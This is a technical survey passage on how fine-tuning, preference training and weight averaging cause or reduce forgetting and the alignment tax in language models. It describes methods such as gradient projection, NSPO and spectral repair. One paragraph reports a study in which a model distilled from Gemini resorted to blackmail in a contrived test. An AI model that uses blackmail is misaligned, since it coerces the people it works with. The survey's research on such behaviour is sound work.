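A KL penalty on the new task does not directly protect other tasks, but the divergence may predict how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with rewards for correct answers and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks.

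One study compared the best tradeoffs that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could reach, using dozens of models trained with different settings. At equal performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less. Their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed, while the SFT models' scores fell, most sharply after training on mathematics.

To look for the cause, they used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They pretrained it on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The table shows how well several quantities predicted forgetting. *R²* is the share of the variation that a fitted quadratic curve explains.

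| Quantity | *R²* |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the starting model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the trained model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix of the old task | 0.58 |
| Distance that the activations moved | 0.55 |
| Unweighted weight change (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

The RLHF penalty uses the version in the second row. The version in the top row had an *R²* of 0.71 for the language models.

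The Fisher-weighted distance should approximate the KL divergence on the old task, and so should predict forgetting well. It did not, which suggests that the updates were too large for the approximation. (The researchers also checked whether sparse updates explain low forgetting. In their experiments, the sparsity came from rounding in bfloat16 and disappeared in 32-bit precision, with no change in performance.)

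The results on features are mixed. SFT changed the model's features on unrelated text much more than reinforcement learning did, at similar accuracy on the new task. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the starting model was 0.56 after SFT and 0.94 after reinforcement learning, measured with a version of CKA that compares only nearest neighbors. But in the small network, the same amount of activation change came with different amounts of forgetting under different training methods, which fits the distinction between movement and distortion.

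### The oracle distribution

To test whether a smaller KL divergence reduces forgetting or is only correlated with less of it, Shenfeld and colleagues varied the divergence while keeping the training method the same. In the digit task, many label distributions give perfect accuracy, and one of them is closest to the starting model.

Suppose the starting network labels an image of a 4 as 4 with probability 0.3, as 8 with probability 0.2, as 0 with probability 0.1, and as an odd digit with probability 0.4 in total. Dropping the odd labels and rescaling the others gives 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. The divergence of this distribution from the original, averaged over its own labels, is log(1/0.6), or 0.51, the smallest of any perfectly accurate distribution. A rule that labels every even digit 0 is just as accurate, but its divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3.

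Shenfeld and colleagues ran ordinary SFT on labels drawn from the closest distribution, which they call the oracle distribution, and the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning also matched the tradeoff of reinforcement learning. The output distribution a model learns therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm used to train it.

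Reinforcement learning tends toward the closest solution because it reweights answers that the model already gives. With rewards of 0 or 1, keeping only the correct samples produces exactly the rescaled distribution in the example. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating such steps converges to the closest perfect policy, but their proof assumes a family of policies with a simpler geometry than neural networks generally have.

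### The case for on-policy data

*Retaining by Doing* also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions with SFT lowered its performance on other tasks by 38.5 points, while GRPO raised that performance slightly.

However, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variance in forgetting. This figure pools three tasks whose divergences range from below 1 to above 1,200, so the relation could be closer within each task. Comparisons within tasks are harder to reconcile with the KL account. The study compared SFT on a larger model's answers with SFT on correct answers from the starting model, using two models and three tasks. In four of the six cases, the run with the larger divergence forgot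 less.

The researchers instead attribute GRPO's low forgetting to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group, learned less than with GRPO but showed similarly little forgetting in most cases. SFT on answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, so it isn't enough for the data to be on-policy at the start. When the current model generated new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT reached high accuracy with mild forgetting or none.

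On-policy data does not always prevent models from losing general capability. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO, which trains a model on its own responses, to steer models toward responses that a safety classifier accepts. Without a KL penalty, the models became safer but lost much of their general capability. Adding the penalty reduced this loss but also removed much of the safety gain.

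The difference may arise because the rewards in the other two studies favored correct answers, which the starting models often gave already, while a safety reward may require larger changes in behavior. In a simulation with simple probability distributions, *Retaining by Doing* likewise found that reinforcement learning begins to cause forgetting when the target is far from anything the policy already does.

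### What this means for DPO

DPO on stored pairs does not sample from the current policy, so it lacks the feature that *Retaining by Doing* credits. Under the KL account, stored pairs can still be harmless if the final policy stays close to the starting one, but the DPO loss does not measure that distance on the policy's own responses.

In one comparison, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the science questions with four objectives, including a stored-pair method. The objectives differed in whether the data were on-policy and whether the loss also lowered the probability of incorrect answers.

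| | Only correct answers | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Stored | SFT | SimPO |

The two on-policy methods had similar tradeoffs and smaller KL divergences at the same accuracy. SimPO behaved like SFT. Lowering the probability of incorrect answers therefore does not explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

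This is fairly direct evidence against stored pairs, but not against DPO in particular. The pairs contrasted correct answers with another model's incorrect ones, so they did not express human preferences. SimPO also has no reference model, unlike DPO. Thede and colleagues found much less forgetting with DPO than with SFT, which suggests that DPO on stored pairs need not behave like SFT.

In summarization experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, PPO and GRPO did better than DPO on news articles. This suggests the same conclusion, but the experiments measured how well preferences transferred, not what the models forgot. A cleaner comparison would keep the DPO loss and the judge fixed, vary only whether the pairs are stored or newly sampled, and compare models with equal preference accuracy.

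Newly sampled preference pairs may still be poor training data. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, DPO lowered refusal rates even though the starting models had written the pairs themselves. The problem came from the similarity of the two responses in each pair, which fresh sampling would not necessarily fix.

### Removing capability directions from the gradient

Gradient projection changes the update itself instead of adding a penalty. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes a version called orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), which works as follows:

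1. Choose a small set of reference examples for each capability to protect. The main experiments use 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each set. The directions these gradients span form the capability subspace, which here has only two dimensions.
3. Convert them into perpendicular vectors of length 1, the columns of a matrix *U*.
4. Before each training step, replace the safety gradient *g* with *g − U(Uᵀg)*, which has no component in the capability subspace.
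5. Recompute *U* every *K* steps, with *K* = 5 for DPO and *K* = 30 for SFT.

In an example with two weights and one capability, let the reference gradient be (1, 1) and the safety gradient be (1, −3). The component of the safety gradient along (1, 1) is (−1, −1), and subtracting it leaves (2, −2). The table shows the first-order effect of one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Gradient | Step | Change in safety loss | Change in reference loss |
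|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (1, −3) | (−0.1, 0.3) | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Projected, (2, −2) | (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.8 | 0 |

The projected step keeps 80% of the safety improvement without raising the reference loss. But the formula removes the shared component even when that component would lower the reference loss. With a safety gradient of (3, 1), for example, an ordinary step would have lowered the reference loss by 0.4, and the projected step loses that gain.

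The main DPO experiments used stored pairs in which the chosen response was a refusal by GPT-4o mini. The table gives scores in percent. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, SimpleQA tests short factual answers, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Model | Training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before DPO | 56.6 | 1.9 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
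| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 97.7 | 0.3 | 66.2 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 0.6 | 69.6 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO with OGPSA | 85.9 | 3.1 | 71.6 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before DPO | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 63.6 | 1.6 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO with LoRA | 69.0 | 1.0 | 73.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO with OGPSA | 72.6 | 3.4 | 72.8 | 63.4 |

In Llama, DPO lowered the instruction-following score by 26 points. OGPSA recovered most of that loss, but its model resisted fewer jailbreaks than the DPO model did. The LoRA run is a fairer comparison because its jailbreak score is similar to OGPSA's, and OGPSA still did better on the other three tests. In Qwen, DPO lowered the MMLU and instruction-following scores only slightly, so OGPSA had little to recover there.

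The headline result is less informative because it averages relative changes, so a test with very low scores can dominate it. When SFT preceded DPO on Qwen, OGPSA raised the average gain over the starting model from 33.98% to 42.74%. The SimpleQA score rose from 0.53% to 3.03%, and those 2.5 points account for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement in the average.

### Keeping each layer's output fixed

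Null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), the method Niu and colleagues propose, protects features instead of losses. Let the columns of a matrix *K* be the vectors that enter one layer when the starting model processes general text, and let *W* be the layer's weights. If training changes the weights by *Δ* and *ΔK = 0*, then

$$(W+\Delta)K = WK$$

and the layer's output on that text stays the same. If this holds in every layer and training changes nothing else, the features of the text stay exactly the same throughout the network.

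To find the permitted directions, Niu and colleagues collect these vectors from 1,000 examples of general instructions, mathematics and code. They compute the eigenvectors of *KKᵀ* and keep those with eigenvalues below 0.0005, rather than exactly zero, because real data rarely leave any direction completely unused. They then project each GRPO gradient onto these directions and drop the KL penalty.

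NSPO is designed so that the features of safety prompts can move while those of general text should stay in place. In the classifier theory, uneven movement does harm because the head changes to fit the inputs whose features moved and no longer matches the features that didn't. That mismatch can't arise if the projection also keeps the head's output on general text fixed. Niu and colleagues report the expected pattern in plots of the hidden states, where NSPO moved the features of safety prompts further than ordinary GRPO did and those of general prompts about as far. But the plots were made with t-SNE, which does not reliably preserve distances, so they can't establish how large the movements were.

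In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, NSPO reduced the success rate of HarmBench's harmful requests from 13.8% to 0.5%, and none of seven capability scores fell by more than 0.04 points. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the largest fall was 2.9 points, on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the model's answers with another model's. GSM8K, another of the tests, draws on the same collection of problems as the reference data for mathematics, so it is an easy test of whether the protection extends to other text.

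*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) later reported much less favorable results for NSPO. It tested the method on four models and averaged the success rate of harmful requests over seven benchmarks. The average fell from 2.87% to 1.18% in Qwen3-4B but stayed within 0.1 percentage points of its starting value in the other three models, including both that Niu and colleagues had used. General capabilities hardly changed, but that doesn't show that NSPO protects them if training hardly changed the model's behavior.

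### Whether the protection lasts

Springer and colleagues object that a direction which is safe at the start of training may not remain safe. They study the reverse problem, in which later fine-tuning on harmless data makes an aligned model unsafe, but the geometry is similar. Write *g* for the fine-tuning gradient at the start and *H* for the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. After a short time *t*, gradient flow has moved the weights by approximately

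$$-t\,g+\tfrac{1}{2}t^2 Hg$$

If *g* is orthogonal to the directions on which safety depends, the first term does no damage, but *Hg* can still point partly along those directions. Movement along them then grows as *t²*. The loss of safety grows as the square of that movement, or *t⁴*, so doubling the time early in training would multiply the loss by 16.

This theorem describes ordinary training whose gradient happens to start out orthogonal to the sensitive directions. If a method projects *every* gradient away from a fixed set of directions, it also removes the harmful part of *Hg*, and the weights never move along those directions. However, the sensitive directions can still change, and Springer and colleagues say that curvature defeats projections unless developers keep updating the projections. Their experiments test whether an update's overlap with sensitive directions predicts harm,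 but they don't test whether projected training fails over time.

A simple example shows how much it helps to recompute the gradient often. Let the loss on an old skill be half the squared distance from the origin, and let the weights start at (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5. Moving at a right angle to the gradient leaves the loss unchanged to first order, but if the weights keep going in that direction for a distance of 1, they reach (1, 1), where the loss is 1. If they cover the same distance in ten equal steps, each at a right angle to a newly computed gradient, the loss ends at 0.55. With a hundred steps it ends at 0.505, still slightly above its starting value.

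OGPSA's results with different update intervals only partly support this. In Qwen2.5-7B, the SimpleQA score after DPO was 3.49% with *K* = 2, 3.35% with *K* = 5 and 2.91% with *K* = 10. With a fixed basis, it was 1.50%, no better than without projection. But MMLU was highest with the fixed basis, and instruction following showed no clear trend. Resistance to jailbreaks rose from 65.0% at *K* = 10 to 80.6% at *K* = 2, which is odd for a method that only removes parts of the safety gradient.

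Updating the reference gradient during training doesn't solve every problem with a first-order method. If a model is already optimal on the reference data, the average reference gradient is zero, so there is nothing to project away, but a large enough step in almost any direction could still do harm. Adam also rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so its step may not be orthogonal to the reference gradient even when the projected gradient is.

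Curvature affects NSPO's fixed projection less, because *(W + Δ)K = WK* holds for changes of any size. The projection is weaker for directions with small but nonzero eigenvalues, which may still carry useful information, and for general text that the 1,000 examples don't represent.

### Training only a few tokens

SafeSteer combines on-policy data with a much narrower target. Li and colleagues create a "teacher" by adding a refusal direction to a model's hidden states, which makes it refuse even harmless requests. They compare the teacher's token probabilities with the original model's and select the 50 tokens whose probabilities the added direction raises most consistently. The original model then answers 100 harmful prompts eight times each, and training moves its probabilities for those 50 tokens toward the teacher's. The loss excludes the rest of the vocabulary. SafeSteer uses no preference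 pairs, so it is an alternative to preference training.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average success rate of harmful requests fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and average capability rose slightly, from 68.9% to 69.2%. Safety improved less in the two Llama models.

Restricting the tokens in the loss made a difference even though all the training was on-policy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 45.6% on mathematics and programming before training, 44.9% after SafeSteer, and 41.1% when the loss covered the whole vocabulary.

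Li and colleagues also compared the models' final-layer hidden states at the last token of each of 300 general prompts. They projected these states onto the two directions in which they varied most. The teacher's states had moved far from the original model's, but the trained model's states overlapped almost completely with the original model's.

This is some evidence that SafeSteer leaves general features in place, but a two-dimensional plot can miss changes in thousands of other dimensions. The main plots also show the Llama models, where the success rate of harmful requests had fallen by only 1.2 and 0.2 points, so there was less reason to expect their features to move. The comparison left out harmful prompts, whose features would have to move further than those of general prompts if training had changed features unevenly.

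## Training in stages and averaging weights

In image classifiers, LP-FT reduces feature movement by fitting the head before training the rest of the network. A policy already has a head, so it doesn't need a separate stage to fit one. But developers do train policies in stages, and an earlier stage might also reduce feature movement later. Weight averaging takes place after training and combines the model's weights from before and after, to keep most of the new behavior and most of the old skills.

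### What a first stage could do for a policy

The probe in LP-FT helps because it lowers the error before the features can change. SFT might do the same for preference training by teaching the model to write roughly the right kind of response. Consistent with this, Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO changed over 90% of the weights when its data were unlike anything from an earlier SFT stage, but far fewer in most of the models they examined.

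The analogy is loose because training a probe leaves the features unchanged, while SFT usually trains every weight. DPO also starts by weighting every pair equally, however good the SFT model is. SFT can still shrink the gradient of the chosen response, though not necessarily that of the rejected one. For example, if SFT raises a chosen token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the upward gradient on that token's logit falls to a fifth of its previous size.

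A more literal version would train only the head, or the last few layers, on the preference data before unfreezing the rest. This might protect the features less than it does in a classifier. The DPO loss has no finite minimum when the head can keep widening every margin, so a head-only stage can't bring the gradient to zero. The head also scores every token of every text, so changing it can also do damage. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) note that LP-FT matters most when the classifier starts with random weights, which a policy's head does not. They compared nine remedies for the alignment tax, none of which trained the head first.

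### Where a model's values come from

If SFT makes most of the changes that turn a base model into an assistant, distortion is also more likely to occur during SFT. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested part of this by tracking the opinions that models expressed throughout training. They took 550 prompts on 11 topics from PRISM, a collection written by people in 75 countries, and reworded any statements as questions. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They sampled five answers to each question, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

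They trained Llama and Qwen base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat, an SFT dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, an SFT dataset of synthetic instructions. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models had shifted toward the most common stance in their training data, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

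Preference training on two standard datasets changed these opinions less. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, but some of these numbers are too large for that description. SimPO's effect on immigration is larger than the 0.15 they attribute to SFT on Alpaca, and its effect on climate change is larger still. DPO moved support very little, but it lowered neutrality by 0.10 to 0.13 on all three topics.

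They suspected that the datasets were responsible, because the chosen and rejected responses usually differ in style rather than in opinion. To check, they had a larger model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive response was the chosen one, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 in the small Llama model, more than SFT had changed any stance on that topic. SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO not at all, probably because of PPO's KL penalty, since a weaker penalty allowed more drift. So preference training can change a model's values a lot when the chosen and rejected responses express different values, but in the usual datasets they rarely do.

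Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) describes a similar pattern in much larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The SFT-only and production models scored about the same on refusals of harmful and harmless requests, ethical dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The researchers did not expect this and caution against assuming it holds for other model families.

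SFT may also pass on behaviors that reinforcement learning produced in another model. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, the trained model inherited two of Gemini's odd habits. It doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. When trained on Olmo's original responses to the same prompts, it mostly did neither. If a teacher model acquires a behavior through reinforcement learning, SFT on its responses can pass that behavior to another model.

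Feature distortion depends more on which training stage changes the weights than on where the behavior came from. SFT changes more weights than preference training does, and in Thede and colleagues' comparison it reduced capability about five times as much as DPO did. Most of the distortion in an assistant would therefore probably arise during SFT, and preference training would start from features that were already distorted. Preference training on pairs whose responses contrast unusually strongly could be an exception.

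This inference is indirect because neither group measured features, and a large change in expressed values does not necessarily damage anything. Bhatia and colleagues found no decline on MMLU, HellaSwag and two other benchmarks after SFT, even though the models' opinions had shifted considerably.

### Why averaging weights can work

Let *θ₀* be a model's weights before a training stage and *θ₁* its weights afterward. Weight averaging uses

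$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

with one ratio *α* between 0 and 1 for every weight. It requires no data and no further training, and the averaged model costs no more to run than either parent. The method became popular through *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, the 2021 paper on CLIP, which used it to recover accuracy on unfamiliar images. It is often called WiSE-FT.

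The two-layer network with one feature shows how averaging can reduce distortion. The harmful update from the L2 penalty example raises *v* from 1 to 1.25 and lowers *b₁* from 1 to 0.8, while *b₂* stays at 1. Both outputs in the table should be 1.

| *α* | *v* | *b₁* | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 1.008 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.9 | 1.013 | 1.125 |
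| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 |

Averaging with *α* = 0.5 halves the error on the unfamiliar input and adds only about 1% error on the familiar one. The head and the feature move back together, so they still nearly match.

In this example the training was unnecessary, since the starting model was already correct. Averaging can also help when training is useful. Suppose that along the line between the two sets of weights, *θ₁* is best for reward, *θ₀* is best for the old skills, and the loss on each grows with the square of the distance from its best point. At *α* = 0.5, the averaged model keeps 75% of the gain in reward and has 25% of the loss in skill. At *α* = 0.2, it keeps 36% of the gain and has 4% of the loss.

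None of this is guaranteed when the weights have moved far. If training flipped the sign of every weight in the small network, the outputs would not change, but every weight in the average at *α* = 0.5 would be zero.

### The comparison by Lin and colleagues

Lin and colleagues tested whether averaging weights reduces the alignment tax. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B on example conversations to get *θ₀*, then applied RLHF using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to get *θ₁*. Their main RLHF algorithm was rejection sampling fine-tuning, which repeatedly has the model generate several responses to each prompt and trains it on the one a reward model scores highest. They measured how RLHF affected reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), commonsense questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA) and French-to-English translation. As the reward rose, reading and translation got steadily worse, while commonsense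 scores improved at first and then fell.

They compared averaging with these alternatives:

- early stopping;
- L1 and L2 penalties on the change in the weights;
- LoRA;
- distillation, which penalizes the squared difference between the new and old models' output probabilities;
- a moving average of the weights;
- replay of pretraining text;
- a stronger KL penalty, tested with PPO.

Every method has a setting that trades reward against retained skill, so the researchers varied these settings and compared the resulting curves. All the alternatives to simple averaging in the main comparison reduced the alignment tax, but they also reduced the reward. At equal reward, simple averaging retained more skill than nearly all of them. With PPO, it also did much better than KL penalties with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

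Replay was the strongest competitor to averaging. It did better on reading comprehension but worse on commonsense questions and translation, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues think the replayed sample was too small to represent every skill, since its 400 million tokens were about 0.03% of the pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues had found that replay reduced the decline in scores on SQuAD and DROP, the same two reading tests. How well replay appears to work may therefore depend on which skills a developer tests.

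Lin and colleagues recommend *α* = 0.2, which they report reduces the tax without lowering reward. This is puzzling because, by their formula, that value keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made. Either the reward levels off very early on the line from the pre-RLHF weights to the RLHF weights, or *α* in their experiments is the share given to the pre-RLHF weights.

### Averaging some layers more than others

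Lin and colleagues then divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the other two with their RLHF weights. Averaging the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the old skills. The same happened in models trained with DPO and PPO. Averaging the other blocks gave different tradeoffs.

This led to heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each block its own ratio. It fixes the mean of the ratios and searches for the combination with the highest reward. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, it approximates reward with the probability that the averaged model gives to responses generated by the RLHF model. Three blocks worked better than six or nine. With more blocks, reward rose but reading comprehension fell, probably because the search overfitted.

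They also applied this version to two public models with about 7 billion parameters. Zephyr-7B-β is a Mistral model trained with DPO, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma is based on Gemma. They measured how often GPT-4 judged each model's answers better than its own.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
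| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but most of the gains are small, and those below half a point could be noise.

To explain why averaging helps, Lin and colleagues propose that it combines different features. In their simplified classifier, each model relies on *n* features, the two models share *n_o* of them, and each feature fails with probability *p*. If both models do the same task, averaging spreads the prediction over more features, which are less likely to fail together. If the tasks have nothing in common, the extra features are useless. The difference in benefit between these two cases is

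$$F_p\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right) - F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt n\big)$$

where *F_p* is a function that rises with its argument. With no shared features, the argument on the left is 1.41 times the one on the right. With half the features shared it is 1.15 times as large, and with identical features there is no difference. The researchers argue that early layers compute basic features, such as word meanings, which both the old skills and the preference task need. Averaging should therefore help most there.

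The weak point is that the two models probably share almost all their features, since the RLHF model is a lightly changed copy of the starting model. If they share 90%, the argument is only 1.03 times as large, which leaves little room for improvement.

A simpler explanation is that RLHF changed the early layers in ways that helped neither goal, so undoing part of the change helped both. This would also favor training the later layers first, since the early layers would then stay close to where they started. If restoring the early block completely worked as well as averaging it, diversity would not be the reason.

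### When merging fails

Harmon and colleagues, who counted the individual answers that models lose and gain, got much worse results from averaging. They merged three 7-billion-parameter models with the checkpoints they had started from. Mixing in even a little of the earlier model lowered performance in Qwen2.5-Coder and severely lowered it in OpenThinker3. Merging brought small overall gains in OpenThinker, but the merged model lost a moderate number of answers that the trained one had got right.

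They suggest two reasons: they merged only two checkpoints, whereas earlier work often merged eight or more, and their checkpoints may have been unusually far apart. The number of checkpoints can't explain the difference from Lin and colleagues, who also merged only two. Distance is a more plausible explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder was pretrained further on a large amount of code, and the OpenThinker models had supervised training on long reasoning examples. RLHF probably moves the weights much less, since Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed weights far less than the training stage before it.

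The studies also differ in which training stage the averaging can undo. Lin and colleagues averaged an RLHF model with its SFT version, which can reverse damage from RLHF but not from SFT. If SFT causes most of the damage, a developer would have to average with the base model instead, and that is more likely to fail because the two models' weights are further apart.

Averaging can also restore calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that alignment makes models overconfident and that interpolating between the weights from before and after alignment recovers much of the lost calibration. Some of the interpolated models were also more accurate than either original model.

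Both effects make sense if the model's scores change roughly in proportion to its weights. Suppose the original model scores one answer 1 point above its only rival, which means 73% confidence, and the aligned model scores it 4 points above, which means 98%. Averaging the two models' weights would then give a lead of about 2.5 points, which means 92% confidence.

Unlike temperature scaling, averaging can also change the top answer. If the correct answer leads by 2 points in one model and trails by 1 in the other, it leads by half a point in the average. When the two models make different mistakes, the average can correct some of each, which is how a merged model can outperform both of the models it combines.

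This success is compatible with the failures Harmon and colleagues found, because confidence can improve while particular facts disappear. Benchmark scores can miss other problems. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* (2026) covers sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and reports that merging can degrade the text they write even when overall performance seems to improve. Its merges include extrapolation, which moves the weights past *θ₁* instead of back toward *θ₀*.

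### Keeping only the strong directions

Averaging shrinks the useful and harmful parts of an update equally. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) try to separate them. For each weight matrix, they use the singular value decomposition to split the change made by fine-tuning into directions of different strengths. They assume that a few strong directions contain what the model learned and that the many weak ones are mostly noise from training on small random batches.

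The cutoff comes from random matrix theory. For a square matrix, it is about 2.86 times the median singular value. If the singular values are 10, 4, 1.2, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the median is 1, so the method keeps the directions with singular values 10 and 4 and removes the other five. It then adds what remains to the original weights. Like averaging, the method needs only the two checkpoints.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 results, 30 fell and 55 rose by at least three points. In the worst case, training Qwen on medical questions lowered its score on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%. The table shows how much of these losses each method reversed and how much of the gains it kept.

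| Method | Losses reversed (%) | Gains on other benchmarks kept (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral repair | 80.9 | 73.1 | 83.3 |
| Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) | 76.3 | 55.8 | 76.4 |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 85.8 | 4.7 | 16.3 |

The combined score also counts performance on the training task and on benchmarks that had hardly changed. Spectral repair leads mainly because it keeps gains. Averaging reversed more of the largest losses, and it did better than spectral repair in four of the seven Llama runs and tied in two. Spectral repair did better in six of the seven Qwen runs and tied in the other.

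Repair also restored some safety behavior that the fine-tuning had weakened. The Llama model refused 88% of harmful requests at the start, 75.5% after training on a commonsense task, and 84% after the repair.

All 14 runs used supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't known whether spectral repair would reduce a tax from preference training. The method keeps the strongest directions in each update, but other evidence suggests those directions do harm. Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced forgetting by weakening the strongest new directions in LoRA models, and Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the strongest direction from each update. Spectral repair would also leave an ordinary LoRA model unchanged. A rank-16 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so the median is zero and every direction with a nonzero singular value passes the cutoff.

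The successful repairs also fit the linear theory of distortion poorly. In the two-layer network, each gradient step changes the feature matrix along a single direction, and the same change both fits the new data and distorts the features. The harm should therefore be in the strong directions, which spectral repair keeps. If removing the weak directions restores a skill, the loss probably came from changes that weren't necessary for the new task.
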